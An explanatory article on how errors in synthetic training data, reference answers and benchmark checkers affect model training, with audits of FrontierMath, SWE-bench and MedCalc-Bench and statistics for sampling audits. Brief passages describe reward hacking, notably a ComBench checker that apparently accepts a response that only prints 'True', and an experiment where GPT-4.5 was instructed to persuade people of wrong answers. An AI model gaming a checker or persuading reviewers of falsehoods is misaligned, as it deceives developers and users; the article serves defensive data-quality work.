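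Plausible wrong answers do more harm than random ones, which can be almost harmless. Gupta and Joshi report a study that used the model's own errors as wrong reference answers. Averaged over five mathematical tests, the student model lost 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers came from these errors and 9.8 points when all of them did. However, 16.4% of the supposed errors turned out to be correct.

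The 9.8-point loss from training on a dataset with almost no right answers is an average, and it does not reflect all of the damage. When the student could make several attempts at a problem, it was less likely than the untrained model to get at least one right, because training had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

Correcting the scores didn't help here, even with the true error rates, because the errors were tied to particular questions. Only rechecking the reference answers worked. Such errors are a serious problem for synthetic pairs, because a teacher and student from the same model family are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

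### Training round after round

Many developers train each new model on output from the previous one, which can cause a loss of quality called model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect checker can prevent it.

They first show that an outside checker is necessary because a model can produce good answers without being able to pick them out. They trained a model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and had it write 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%.

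Their theorem then gives a threshold for how good the checker has to be. If it accepts a share a of right items and a share f of wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the teacher's error rate is below:

1 / (1 + f/a)

This is the same as requiring that more of the accepted items be right than wrong. The trained model reaches 100% accuracy below the threshold, but above it accuracy falls to 0% because the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. With no checker, a and f are both 1, so the teacher must be right more than half the time.

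Judge B, from the earlier example, accepts 95% of right items and 20% of wrong ones, which puts the threshold at about 83%. If the teacher gets only 20% of the questions right, 46% of the accepted items are wrong, and by the theorem a model trained on them would still be perfect. Such a generous result rests on strong assumptions:

- Every item has one of two labels, the labels are equally common, and each label's items follow a simple bell-shaped distribution.
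- The student is a linear classifier, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary.
- The checker decides on each item independently and has the same error rates for both labels.
- The amount of training data is infinite, so random errors average out.

The theorem also covers only one round of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that it treats the teacher's mistakes as random label noise, whereas a real teacher's mistakes come from what it has learned. An error that affects only one type of question may be rare in the dataset and still make most answers of that type wrong. A majority of right answers across the whole dataset wouldn't protect the student from learning that error.

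Feng and colleagues also tested checkers on news summaries written by Llama-2. Selecting the summaries with Llama-3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama-2 itself, even though Llama-3 is the stronger model.

### Where the model ends up

Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds when the checker is slightly biased. They used linear regression, in which the student estimates the numbers that link inputs to outputs. The checker has its own values for these numbers and accepts any data point close enough to what those values predict. In each round, the student generates data from its current estimate, the checker filters the data, and the student makes a new estimate from what remains.

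Suppose, as a simplified case, that a student model is estimating a single number. The true value is 3, the checker's estimate is 3.2, and the checker accepts anything between 1.9 and 4.5. The student has seen little real data and starts with a poor estimate of 4.0, so it generates values around 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1. The checker rejects more of the high values than the low ones, and the rest average about 3.54. With plenty of data, the student's next estimates are about 3.35 and 3.27, approaching the checker's 3.2.

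The student improves quickly, but it moves towards 3.2, where the checker removes equal amounts from both sides. The same checker would make an accurate student worse. A student that started at the correct value of 3 would move to about 3.11 in the first round and continue towards 3.2.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this. In one round, filtering can remove more error from chance variation than the checker's bias adds. Over many rounds, the student converges on the checker's estimate of the truth. A stricter checker changes how fast the student converges, but not the value it reaches. The proof assumes that the relationship is linear, that the true value lies within the range the checker allows, that the inputs follow a convenient fixed design, and that each round uses only filtered synthetic data from the latest model. Adding fresh real data could change the result.

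The researchers also tested models other than linear regression. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With filtering, its digits became about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 originals, and without filtering they degenerated. Tests with a small language model that summarised news also agreed with the theory. The digit results show that a checker can add a lot of information through yes-or-no verdicts alone. This is consistent with the long-run result, because a model that starts out poor can improve a lot before the checker's bias limits it.

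Something similar happens when a model checks its own answers in reinforcement learning, using the most common answer in each group as the reference. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where only 37% of these references were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong responses didn't match the wrong reference and were rightly marked wrong. Such training can work for a while, but in another study the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the score the student was training on kept rising.

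An imperfect outside check can still prevent this. One system had Lean try to prove the most common answer before using it as a reference. Only 84.5% of the answers it approved were right, partly because a model had to translate them into Lean first. Even so, for three models, training with this check worked about as well as training with the true answers. One model averaged 35.40% on nine tests with the check and 35.56% with the true answers.

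### Are imperfect checkers good enough?

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect checker is good enough, while others find that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results don't conflict, because the studies that found imperfect checkers adequate mainly tested random errors, while the others tested wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. This explanation seems right, though incomplete. Random errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while consistent errors add up, both in reinforcement learning and over repeated rounds of training.

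But random errors don't always do little harm. One study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It gave the student a fixed amount of training and penalised it for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the student stops changing once the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward leaves it closer to the original model. Longer training alone may therefore not make up for a low J.

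The most reassuring results also come from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of them, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. A model that improves with random rewards can't show how accurate a checker needs to be. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

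The two kinds of error aren't equally harmful either. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the student scored 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. The difference is small and comes from one study, but the risk of exploitation is another reason to consider false acceptances worse. When developers can't reduce both errors, they should usually accept more false rejections in reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning data is scarce, however, Yu and colleagues' results suggest that discarding too much can do more harm than keeping some errors.

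Developers also can't assume that a checker's error rates will stay the same. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a checker without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong responses from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the student's own responses at the start and end of training, and searching separately for responses that a judge model approves regardless of the question. A few percent of scattered errors probably don't justify much human time in a single round of fine-tuning on hard mathematics, but it is worth stopping a reinforcement learning run if the checker always approves one kind of empty response.

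## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Consistent errors do the most damage in training, and developers usually rely on people to find them. Researchers also treat human judgments as correct when they measure a checker's error rates. But in 2026, audits of two well-known test sets, both written or approved by experts, found faults in 42% of the problems in one and at least 16% in the other.

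### What reviewers have to judge

Reviewers are most useful for judgments that no symbolic tool can make, such as whether a task still means what its author intended. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, publish an unusually explicit list of these judgments. ComBench has 100 Olympiad problems in combinatorics. For half of them, a model has to produce an actual object, such as a colouring or a list of pairs, and a Python program written for that problem checks it. A language model drafts the instructions and writes the program, and people review both. The final checklist has nine items, seven of which concern the task and its checker:

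| Item | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Does the task keep the claim made in the original problem? |
| Strength | Is the requested object neither weaker nor stronger than intended? |
| Format | Is it clear how to write the answer? |
| Stored example | Does it satisfy both the instructions and the original problem? |
| Coverage | Does the program check every essential condition? |
| Robustness | Does it reject answers that look plausible but are wrong or incomplete? |
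| Overfitting | Does it accept any valid object, or only ones like the stored example? |

A program can partly test whether a problem's checker is correct. ComBench's pipeline runs every stored example through the problem's checker and discards the problem if the checker rejects any of them. But a checker that accepted everything would also pass this test, so someone still has to compare the checker's code with the problem statement.

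In one problem, two companies run cable cars between *n*² stations on a mountain. The solver must find the smallest number of cars per company that guarantees some pair of stations is linked by both, which is *n*² − *n* + 1. The added task sets *n* to 33, and the solver must find the most cars each company can have with no pair linked by both, which is 33² − 33 = 1,056. A reviewer has to recognise that both tasks test the same fact, since for any *n* the second number is one less than the first.

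The published version of this task still hints at the answer to the original question. Its instructions, which the model sees next to that question, state that each company must have exactly 1,056 cars. A model that identifies 1,056 as 33² − 33 has nearly found the answer, although it still has to prove it. None of the nine checklist items covers whether one part of a task gives away the answer to another.

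The second weakness is in the program, which runs the model's response as Python code and counts it as correct if it prints the word "True". As published, the program would apparently accept a response that only printed "True" and quit, unless the surrounding system prevents this. That may never matter in a test, but a student model could discover it during reinforcement learning. The checklist includes robustness, but a reviewer looking for invalid arrangements of cable cars may not consider a response that contains no arrangement.

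### Faults in sets that experts had approved

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematical problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. Each problem typically takes a researcher several hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, wrote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

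Both figures were much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The hardest tier was no worse than the rest, with 19 of its 50 problems affected, compared with 128 of the other 300.

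Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar. The 42% includes every problem that needed correction or removal, so the share with a wrong reference answer may be lower. Still, the original 2% shows that a list of known errors is a poor guide to the total when nobody has searched systematically.

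SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark in which a model receives a bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the code, and the fix is checked with hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they found.

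The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code that the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults. One of the problems, taken from a bug report, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. A reviewer can easily overlook this when reading the tests next to the reference solution, where the function has that name.

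The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, which the auditors chose because a model often failed them. If the other 362 are all sound, 16.4% of the full set is faulty. The auditors also couldn't find overly lenient tests this way, since models pass those. OpenAI has some interest in the result, because overly strict tests lower its own models' scores, but anyone can check the examples it gives.

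OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, language-model agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks. The other, in which five software engineers reviewed each task, found 249.

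The biggest difference concerned lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If the engineers were right, they were better than the agents at noticing what the tests left out, which is valuable in reinforcement learning because lenient tests reward incomplete fixes. But the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and reviewers who know this may expect to find a fault. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken.

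| Test set | Problems examined | Found faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | 249 (engineers) | 34% |

Machines helped in all three audits, mostly by showing people where to look. The three engineers who first reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem had no such guidance and had to imagine all the correct fixes that a test might reject, while the later auditors could look at problems that a strong model kept failing. But if a model makes the same mistake as the reference answer, it will pass the problem, and nobody will review that problem.

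### Why test sets are relevant to training

A test problem has the same parts as a training problem for reinforcement learning. If developers trained a student model on the diagram-tool task, the model would score 0 for a correct fix that used a different function name. It could then learn to guess hidden names, or get no useful signal from the task.

Test sets probably also get more attention than training data, because they are smaller and companies publish their scores on them. SWE-bench Verified still contained errors after three independent reviews per item, and even that much review would be a lot for a training set of 100,000 pairs.

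These error rates don't carry over to training data in general. A problem that takes a researcher hours has far more room for mistakes than a question about pens and notebooks, and a bug report written for a project's own developers wasn't meant to be understood on its own. The figures are most relevant to the hardest training data, where reviewers and checkers are both less reliable.

### Right arithmetic, wrong medical rule

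MedCalc-Bench, a medical dataset, provides a more direct test because it includes a large training set. It contains 11,100 questions about 55 medical calculations, such as scores that add up points for a patient's illnesses and test results, and each question comes with a patient's notes. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to calculations, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts, and Python programs computed the reference answers.

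The programs add correctly but don't always add the right points. According to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), one of them contains the misspelling "liver_diease", so no patient with liver disease gets any points for it. Another never adds the points for chronic illness to a score used in intensive care, because two parts of the program use different names for the same thing. Neither mistake crashes the program, and running it again produces the same wrong total. A doctor who worked out the score for a single patient with liver disease could notice the missing points.

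Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found other kinds of error. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin value as albumin, which gave a physically impossible result. In another, the program counted one part of a consciousness score twice. A third question asks for a sodium reading to be corrected for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. A calculator can do that correction, but the patient doesn't need it. The best response would be to say that the calculation doesn't apply, but a student trained with the stored number would be penalised for that answer.

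To find such errors, Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each of the 1,047 test answers five times from the notes, without seeing the stored answer. The runs agreed well enough to give a new answer to 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer was a different number from the stored one, and another 66 questions came out as unanswerable.

Three physicians reviewed 50 of the questions where the new and stored answers disagreed most, with one physician per question. In most cases, the physician worked out the answer without seeing either version. The physicians agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the stored answer in 10.

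Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the stored test answers are probably wrong or can't be computed. That figure counts all 286 disagreements as errors, but the physicians sided with the stored answer in a fifth of the cases they reviewed. If the same were true of all 286, about 22% of the test answers would be wrong. The stored answers may also be right more often where the disagreement is smaller. But neither figure includes errors among the 160 questions on which the runs didn't agree with each other, which are probably the hardest. A more cautious estimate is that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers are wrong, and possibly more.

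The physicians are also an imperfect standard. Ye and colleagues note that doctors make calculation errors and disagree about ambiguous cases, which a single opinion per question can't reveal. The physicians also co-wrote the paper, though hiding both answers from them limits how much this could have influenced them.

### What better labels did for training

Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the stored answers and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, both answered 28% of the 50 physician-checked questions correctly. Late in training, the copy trained on the stored answers averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%.

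This is good evidence that errors in reference answers can limit how much a student model learns, and it fits the finding that consistent errors do more harm than random ones. For example, a misspelling that removes the same points from every patient with liver disease teaches the student a false rule. The model trained on the faulty answers still improved by about 10 points.

The size of the gap is less certain. It amounts to about 7 of the 50 questions, and all 50 came from the cases where the two sets of answers differed most. The published margin of 10.6 to 16.6 points seems to cover variation between stages of training, and would be wider if it also allowed for the small number of questions. Some of the gap may come from questions that can't be answered. The student was rewarded for saying so under the new answers, while the original dataset required a number or a date.

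Across all 887 questions with new answers, the model trained on those answers scored 8.7 points higher, but this comparison favours that model because it uses the same answers as the standard. Correcting the data helped less on three other medical test sets, where the gain was about 1 point.

### When a fluent answer persuades the reviewer

Reviewers can also approve a wrong answer because the explanation is convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The participants then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

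In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had been unsure, and GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's original answer. How often it succeeded depended on its record in the first four:

| Record in the first four conversations | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
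| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

About 40% would have switched by chance, so even a model that had just been wrong four times in a row still had some influence. The model persuaded 76% of students when it argued for a true answer and 82% when it argued for a false one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students were right on 51% of these questions before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

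The students did at least learn from experience to trust the unreliable model less. This learning disappeared in the experiments where participants weren't told the right answers. They were persuaded 48% of the time by a model that was always wrong and 38% of the time by one that was always right. Like these participants, reviewers of synthetic data often don't find out whether they were right, because they approve a pair and move on.

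Professional reviewers would probably do better than these students. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult, and the students got only about half of them right at the start. An expert who can work out the answer can check the model's argument against it. GPT-4.5 was also trying to mislead, whereas a teacher model that makes a mistake usually isn't. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did, but most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answers it argued for.

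*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) examined how people evaluated models' answers and found that they often skimmed for familiar names and terms. When an answer was fluent and well organised, evaluators tended to fill its gaps themselves and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. They also struggled to spot logical contradictions. Because the study is qualitative, it doesn't establish how common these failures are.

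Solvers find contradictions much better than human reviewers do, so it helps to send reviewers only the items that have passed a solver. This filtering doesn't help with a well-written explanation of a wrong rule, because the explanation can be free of contradictions.

### Hiding the answer until the reviewer has decided

The reasoning trace in a synthetic pair works like a fluent argument for the stored answer. A reviewer who reads it first is in a similar position to the students who talked to GPT-4.5. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw only a short message giving the model's answer. This was much less persuasive than a conversation. A suggested answer without an explanation may therefore influence reviewers less than a full trace, although the experiment didn't test traces.

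It is safer to show reviewers neither until they have formed their own view. Ye and colleagues did this for most of their physicians' cases, and VeRA's developers did it with their auditors. OpenAI reports that engineers in the SWE-Bench Pro audit had to judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they could see the automatic analysis. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agents did, so they evidently didn't just copy the agents' verdicts.

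In ComBench, by contrast, a language model drafts the task and the grading rules, and reviewers decide whether the draft is acceptable. This saves time, and reviewers can't entirely avoid working from the draft when it is what they are reviewing. But a mistake in a draft is easier to notice than a missing condition. Reviewers could reduce the risk of overlooking one by writing down the conditions they expect before they open the program.

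Working blind doesn't help when the reviewer and the teacher make the same assumption. For instance, the experts in the FYAN study who accepted an added condition because the textbook assumed it would probably have added it themselves if they had worked blind. A second reviewer helps with this only if their background differs from the first reviewer's, for the same reason that a panel of similar judge models adds little.

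Blind review also takes longer, because reviewers have to solve the problem instead of reading a solution. The results on feedback suggest that developers could further improve review by including some items with known faults and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would let reviewers adjust their trust in the teacher and show developers how reliable the reviewers are.

### Replacing annotators, and keeping a few

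Because physicians' time is so limited, Ye and colleagues used a language model for most of the relabelling. No physician individually reviewed the 4,593 new training answers. Their use is still supported by evidence that repeated runs gave consistent answers, that physicians preferred the new answers in the disputed test cases, and that the student model trained on the relabelled data did better on the questions physicians had checked.

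The third is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the model assessing its own work. The first is weak because all the runs came from the same model and could repeat the same mistakes, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians' answers could reveal such mistakes. When they showed that the model was doing a particular calculation wrong, the researchers also revised its answers to other questions about that calculation, so one physician's correction could fix many answers.

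An older study, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), suggests that people can also contribute a lot by writing a small share of the data. Ashok and May trained models on eight datasets for checking claims and answering questions about a text. They kept the amount of data fixed and gradually replaced the human-written items with ones written by GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it considerably. Models trained on 5,000 items did reliably better when people had written 125 of them than when people had written none.

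Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic items would have the same effect as 200 additional human items. The estimate was at least ten times as many for every dataset, and more than 17,000 for one. In that dataset, a human item would have the same effect as about 85 synthetic ones, so human items are better value if each costs less than 85 times as much. (The paper gives a ratio of 73 and states it the wrong way round.) Some of the estimates extend a fitted curve well beyond the data, and they advise against taking the estimates literally.

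Today's teacher models are much better than GPT-3.5, so the numbers are probably out of date. The test questions came from the same human-written collections as the human training items, while GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did and reused more of the source text's wording. Part of the benefit may therefore come from showing the student model what the test questions look like. That would still be useful to developers whose student models will answer questions from people, but it is a different benefit from catching errors. The experiment didn't test whether the people who wrote the 125 items would have improved the data more by reviewing GPT-3.5's answers.

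## How many items must people check before the rest can be approved unseen?

People can't read every pair in a training set of 100,000, so developers have them check a sample and use the result to decide whether to approve the rest. How well the sample predicts the quality of the rest depends on how the pairs were made. The clearest evidence comes from VeRA, the system that turned the question about Alice's apples into a program. Experts audited two kinds of question from its pipeline and got very different results.

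### One program, many questions

In VeRA, each problem has a specification, which consists of a template, a generator and an answer program. The questions that a specification can produce form a family. The pipeline validates each specification only once for the whole family, which Cheng and colleagues call "correctness amortization".

Some specifications keep the original calculation and change only the numbers, names, wording or language. Others change the calculation to make the problem harder. In a harder version of the apple question, Alice buys *m* more apples after giving some away, so the program returns *n* − *k* + *m*.

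When a specification keeps the calculation, the program must reproduce a known answer. A harder problem has no known answer, so a judge model evaluates the program's answer twice and an altered answer three times, in random order, and must be right at least four times out of five.

Experts then audited the questions that had passed:

| | Same calculation, new values | Changed calculation |
|---|---|---|
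| Questions audited | 220 | 2,299 |
| Accepted at first | 220 (100%) | 1,733 (75.4%) |
| Accepted after repair | none needed | 2,187 (95.1%) |

Eleven of the 220 questions only restate the original problem, because the teacher had used up its 20 attempts, so the evidence comes from the other 209. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people don't need to review more questions of this kind from the same sources, but that the harder problems still need an audit.

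The experts found three kinds of error in the harder problems:

- The answer program mishandled a boundary case involving whole numbers or fractions.
- The wording allowed two readings, and the program computed the answer to only one, as in the coat question.
- The sampled values made the problem trivial.

Cheng and colleagues don't count the three kinds of fault separately, and a trivial problem can still have the right answer, so the share of wrong answers may be well below the 24.6% that failed. They fixed each fault at its source, by correcting the code, rewording the question or narrowing the range of values, and then repeated the checks and the audit on that question.

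The judge model had already removed many candidates before the experts saw any. It rejected 44% of the problems based on Beyond-AIME whose programs ran properly, yet 27% of those the experts audited still failed. A better judge might reduce the experts' work. In a side study with 195 proposed answers to competition problems, a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 18% of the wrong answers and rejected 48% of the right ones. When five copies of the model with different instructions debated each answer, the rates fell to 2% and 36%, but this took up to 25 model calls per answer.

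VeRA is meant to renew tests. Cheng and colleagues note that the same specifications can label training data, but they don't report training a student model on such data. The difference matters for an audit because a test needs one or two questions from each program, while a training set might take a thousand, so a fault in one program would appear in the training data many times.

### What a clean sample establishes

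Suppose that a share *q* of all the items is wrong. The chance that *n* independently drawn items are all right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 209 items and a *q* of 1.4%, that chance is about 5%. A completely clean audit would therefore be a surprise if 1.4% or more of the items were wrong. Solving for the error rate at which the chance is exactly 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but the smallest samples, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

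| Items checked, none wrong | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 209 | 1.4% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the last figure for false alarms raised by a detector of AI-written text. It also warns against reading the bound as the probability that the error rate is low. The 95% means that the method gives a bound that is too low in at most 5% of audits.

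The size of the dataset hardly affects how many items people must check if the goal is to limit the percentage of errors. If a sample of 299 pairs contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1% for a dataset of 10,000 pairs or 10 million, although a 1% error rate in the larger set would mean 100,000 wrong pairs.

A random sample from a good dataset can easily contain errors. If 0.5% of the pairs are wrong, a sample of 299 will be entirely correct only 22% of the time. The developer can still establish an error rate below 1% after finding errors, but this takes a total sample of 473 items if one is wrong, or 628 if two are. The developer has to choose the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps adding items until the result looks good will sometimes succeed by luck. Sequential methods allow an audit to stop early, but they use different formulas.

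The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every wrong item. If they notice only four in five, the bound of 1.4% becomes about 1.8%.

### When errors come in clusters

Suppose 100 programs each produce 1,000 pairs, and two of the programs always give the wrong answer. A reviewer checks 299 pairs, all from ten programs chosen at random. There is an 81% chance that neither faulty program is among the ten. In that case, the reviewer would find no errors and calculate an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, although 2% of the pairs are wrong. The 1% bound assumes that the pairs were drawn independently, but the reviewer had only ten independent chances to find a faulty program.

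A random sample from the whole finished dataset avoids this mistake because every pair has the same chance of selection, whichever program produced it. But developers often audit an early batch and then keep generating pairs. They then need to know which factors varied among the pairs they sampled.

VeRA's 209 questions came from 149 families, one per program; 60 families supplied two questions each and the other 89 supplied one. Cheng and colleagues give a bound of 1.4% if every question counts and 2.0% if each family counts once. The 1.4% bound is reasonable for more questions from the same programs in the same proportions, since the generator drew new values for each question. The 2.0% bound is safer if the teacher writes new programs for similar problems, because the relevant sample is then the 149 programs.

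Neither bound gives much assurance about any single program. Suppose that four of the programs with only one audited question give wrong answers for half of their possible values. The chance that all four pass the audit is about 6%. A developer who then drew 1,000 questions from each of the 149 programs would get about 2,000 wrong answers. That is only 1.3% of the total, but all the errors would be in four types of question, and a student model learns consistent errors more readily than scattered ones.

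Reviewers should therefore see at least one item from every program, and more from the programs that will supply the most data. Random checks find rare faults slowly. If a program is wrong for a tenth of its values, a reviewer needs 29 random items from it to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Reviewers may find the fault much sooner by trying the largest, smallest and other unusual values, especially since mishandled boundaries were among the errors in VeRA's harder problems. These hand-picked items can't count towards the random sample, because they don't represent the rest.

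Different programs can also share a fault. A teacher that misreads "a further 20% discount" may repeat the mistake in every program about discounts, and a careless instruction in the teacher's prompt can affect a whole batch. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* mentions shared authorship and related prompts as reasons the simple formula may not apply.

### A separate sample for each kind of item

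The 75.4% first-time pass rate for VeRA's harder problems averages very different groups. More than half of the audited problems came from old AIME competitions, and 79% of those passed. The other sources varied more, and for each of them a judge model also picked the hardest-looking problem from a separate pool of up to five candidates.

| Source of the original problem | Ordinary candidates that passed | Hardest-looking candidates that passed |
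|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 II | 90.0% of 70 | 78.6% of 14 |
| Beyond-AIME | 73.0% of 500 | 69.0% of 100 |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 63.5% of 244 | 54.0% of 50 |

The hardest-looking problems failed more often for every source, although 14 problems are too few to show much on their own. A likely reason is that a mistake can make a problem look difficult. Developers who keep only the questions a model struggles with will probably collect faulty ones for the same reason. They should draw their audit sample after this selection, since a sample drawn before it would underestimate the error rate.

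Sampling each group separately takes many more reviews. If a developer splits 299 reviews evenly among ten groups, each group gets about 30, and finding no errors in a group shows only, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 9.5%. Bounding each group's error rate at 1% takes 299 reviews per group, or 2,990 in total, and each bound still has a 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, each group needs 528 reviews. Dividing the data makes sense only where there is some reason to expect different error rates, for example because the groups differ in subject, checker or difficulty.

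People also need to check a new sample when the teacher model changes. GPT-5 wrote the specifications behind VeRA's 220 audited questions. Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write new versions of AIME problems, but the 1.4% bound doesn't cover those.

It also does not cover the questions that GPT-5 based on GSM8K, the grade-school set. No expert audited those questions, so the evidence that they are sound is indirect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original questions but only 10 of the new ones, which suggests that rewriting removed some faulty items. But GPT-5 also wrote the answer programs. If it misread a question the same way when writing the program and when taking the test, its answer would match the program's wrong answer and the fault would go undetected.

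Repairing a pipeline, like changing the teacher, makes the earlier error rate out of date. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) sets out the rule that labels used to improve a filter can't also certify the improved version. For example, when *X-Coder*'s reviewers found tests with empty expected outputs, the developers added a filter for them. The error rate from that review no longer describes the filtered data, but removing the known errors from the calculation would give too low a rate, because the filter was built to catch exactly those errors. Measuring the new rate requires a fresh sample.

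### Checking what the checker rejected

An audit of accepted pairs can't show how many good pairs the checker rejected. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this for filters that decide which documents people will read, and the argument carries over easily. If two datasets have identical accepted pairs, but the rejected pairs are all wrong in one and all right in the other, reviewers who see only the accepted pairs can't distinguish the datasets.

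Reviewers therefore need to sample the rejected pairs as well. Suppose the checker rejects 30% of the candidates, and a random sample of 299 rejected pairs contains no good ones. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the rejected pairs are good, so the checker has wrongly rejected less than 0.3% of all candidates.

That can still be a serious loss if good pairs are rare. If only 1% of candidates are good, as may happen with very hard problems, losing 0.5% of all candidates could mean losing half the good ones.

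Developers need far more reviews to limit the number of good pairs lost than to limit the percentage. For 100,000 rejected pairs, reviewers would have to check about 2,950 and find no good ones to rule out 100 or more losses, and about 26,000 to rule out 10 or more. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit can do much better, even one that uses each result to choose the next item.

VeRA's expert audit covered only candidates that had passed the automatic checks, so it doesn't show how many of the 44% that the judge rejected were sound problems. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the judge is most likely to reject the hardest tasks, which are often the ones developers most want to keep.

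### Sending doubtful items to experts

When a sample shows too many errors, a developer can keep the dataset by having experts correct the items the model is least sure about and accepting the model's answers for the rest. Several methods do this with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee differs between methods.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 200 wrong. Experts check the 700 least certain items and correct every error there, which leaves 30 errors among the 300 they didn't check. There are now three possible error rates:

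- 3% of the finished dataset is wrong (30 of 1,000).
- 10% of the unchecked labels are wrong (30 of 300).
- 15% of the model's errors escaped the experts (30 of 200).

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, limit the first rate. Their method has four steps:

1. A model labels every item and gives an uncertainty score for each.
2. Experts label a random sample.
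3. For each possible cut-off score, the sample gives an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if the model's labels below that cut-off stood.
4. The method raises the cut-off as far as it can while keeping this bound within the chosen limit, and experts label everything above it.

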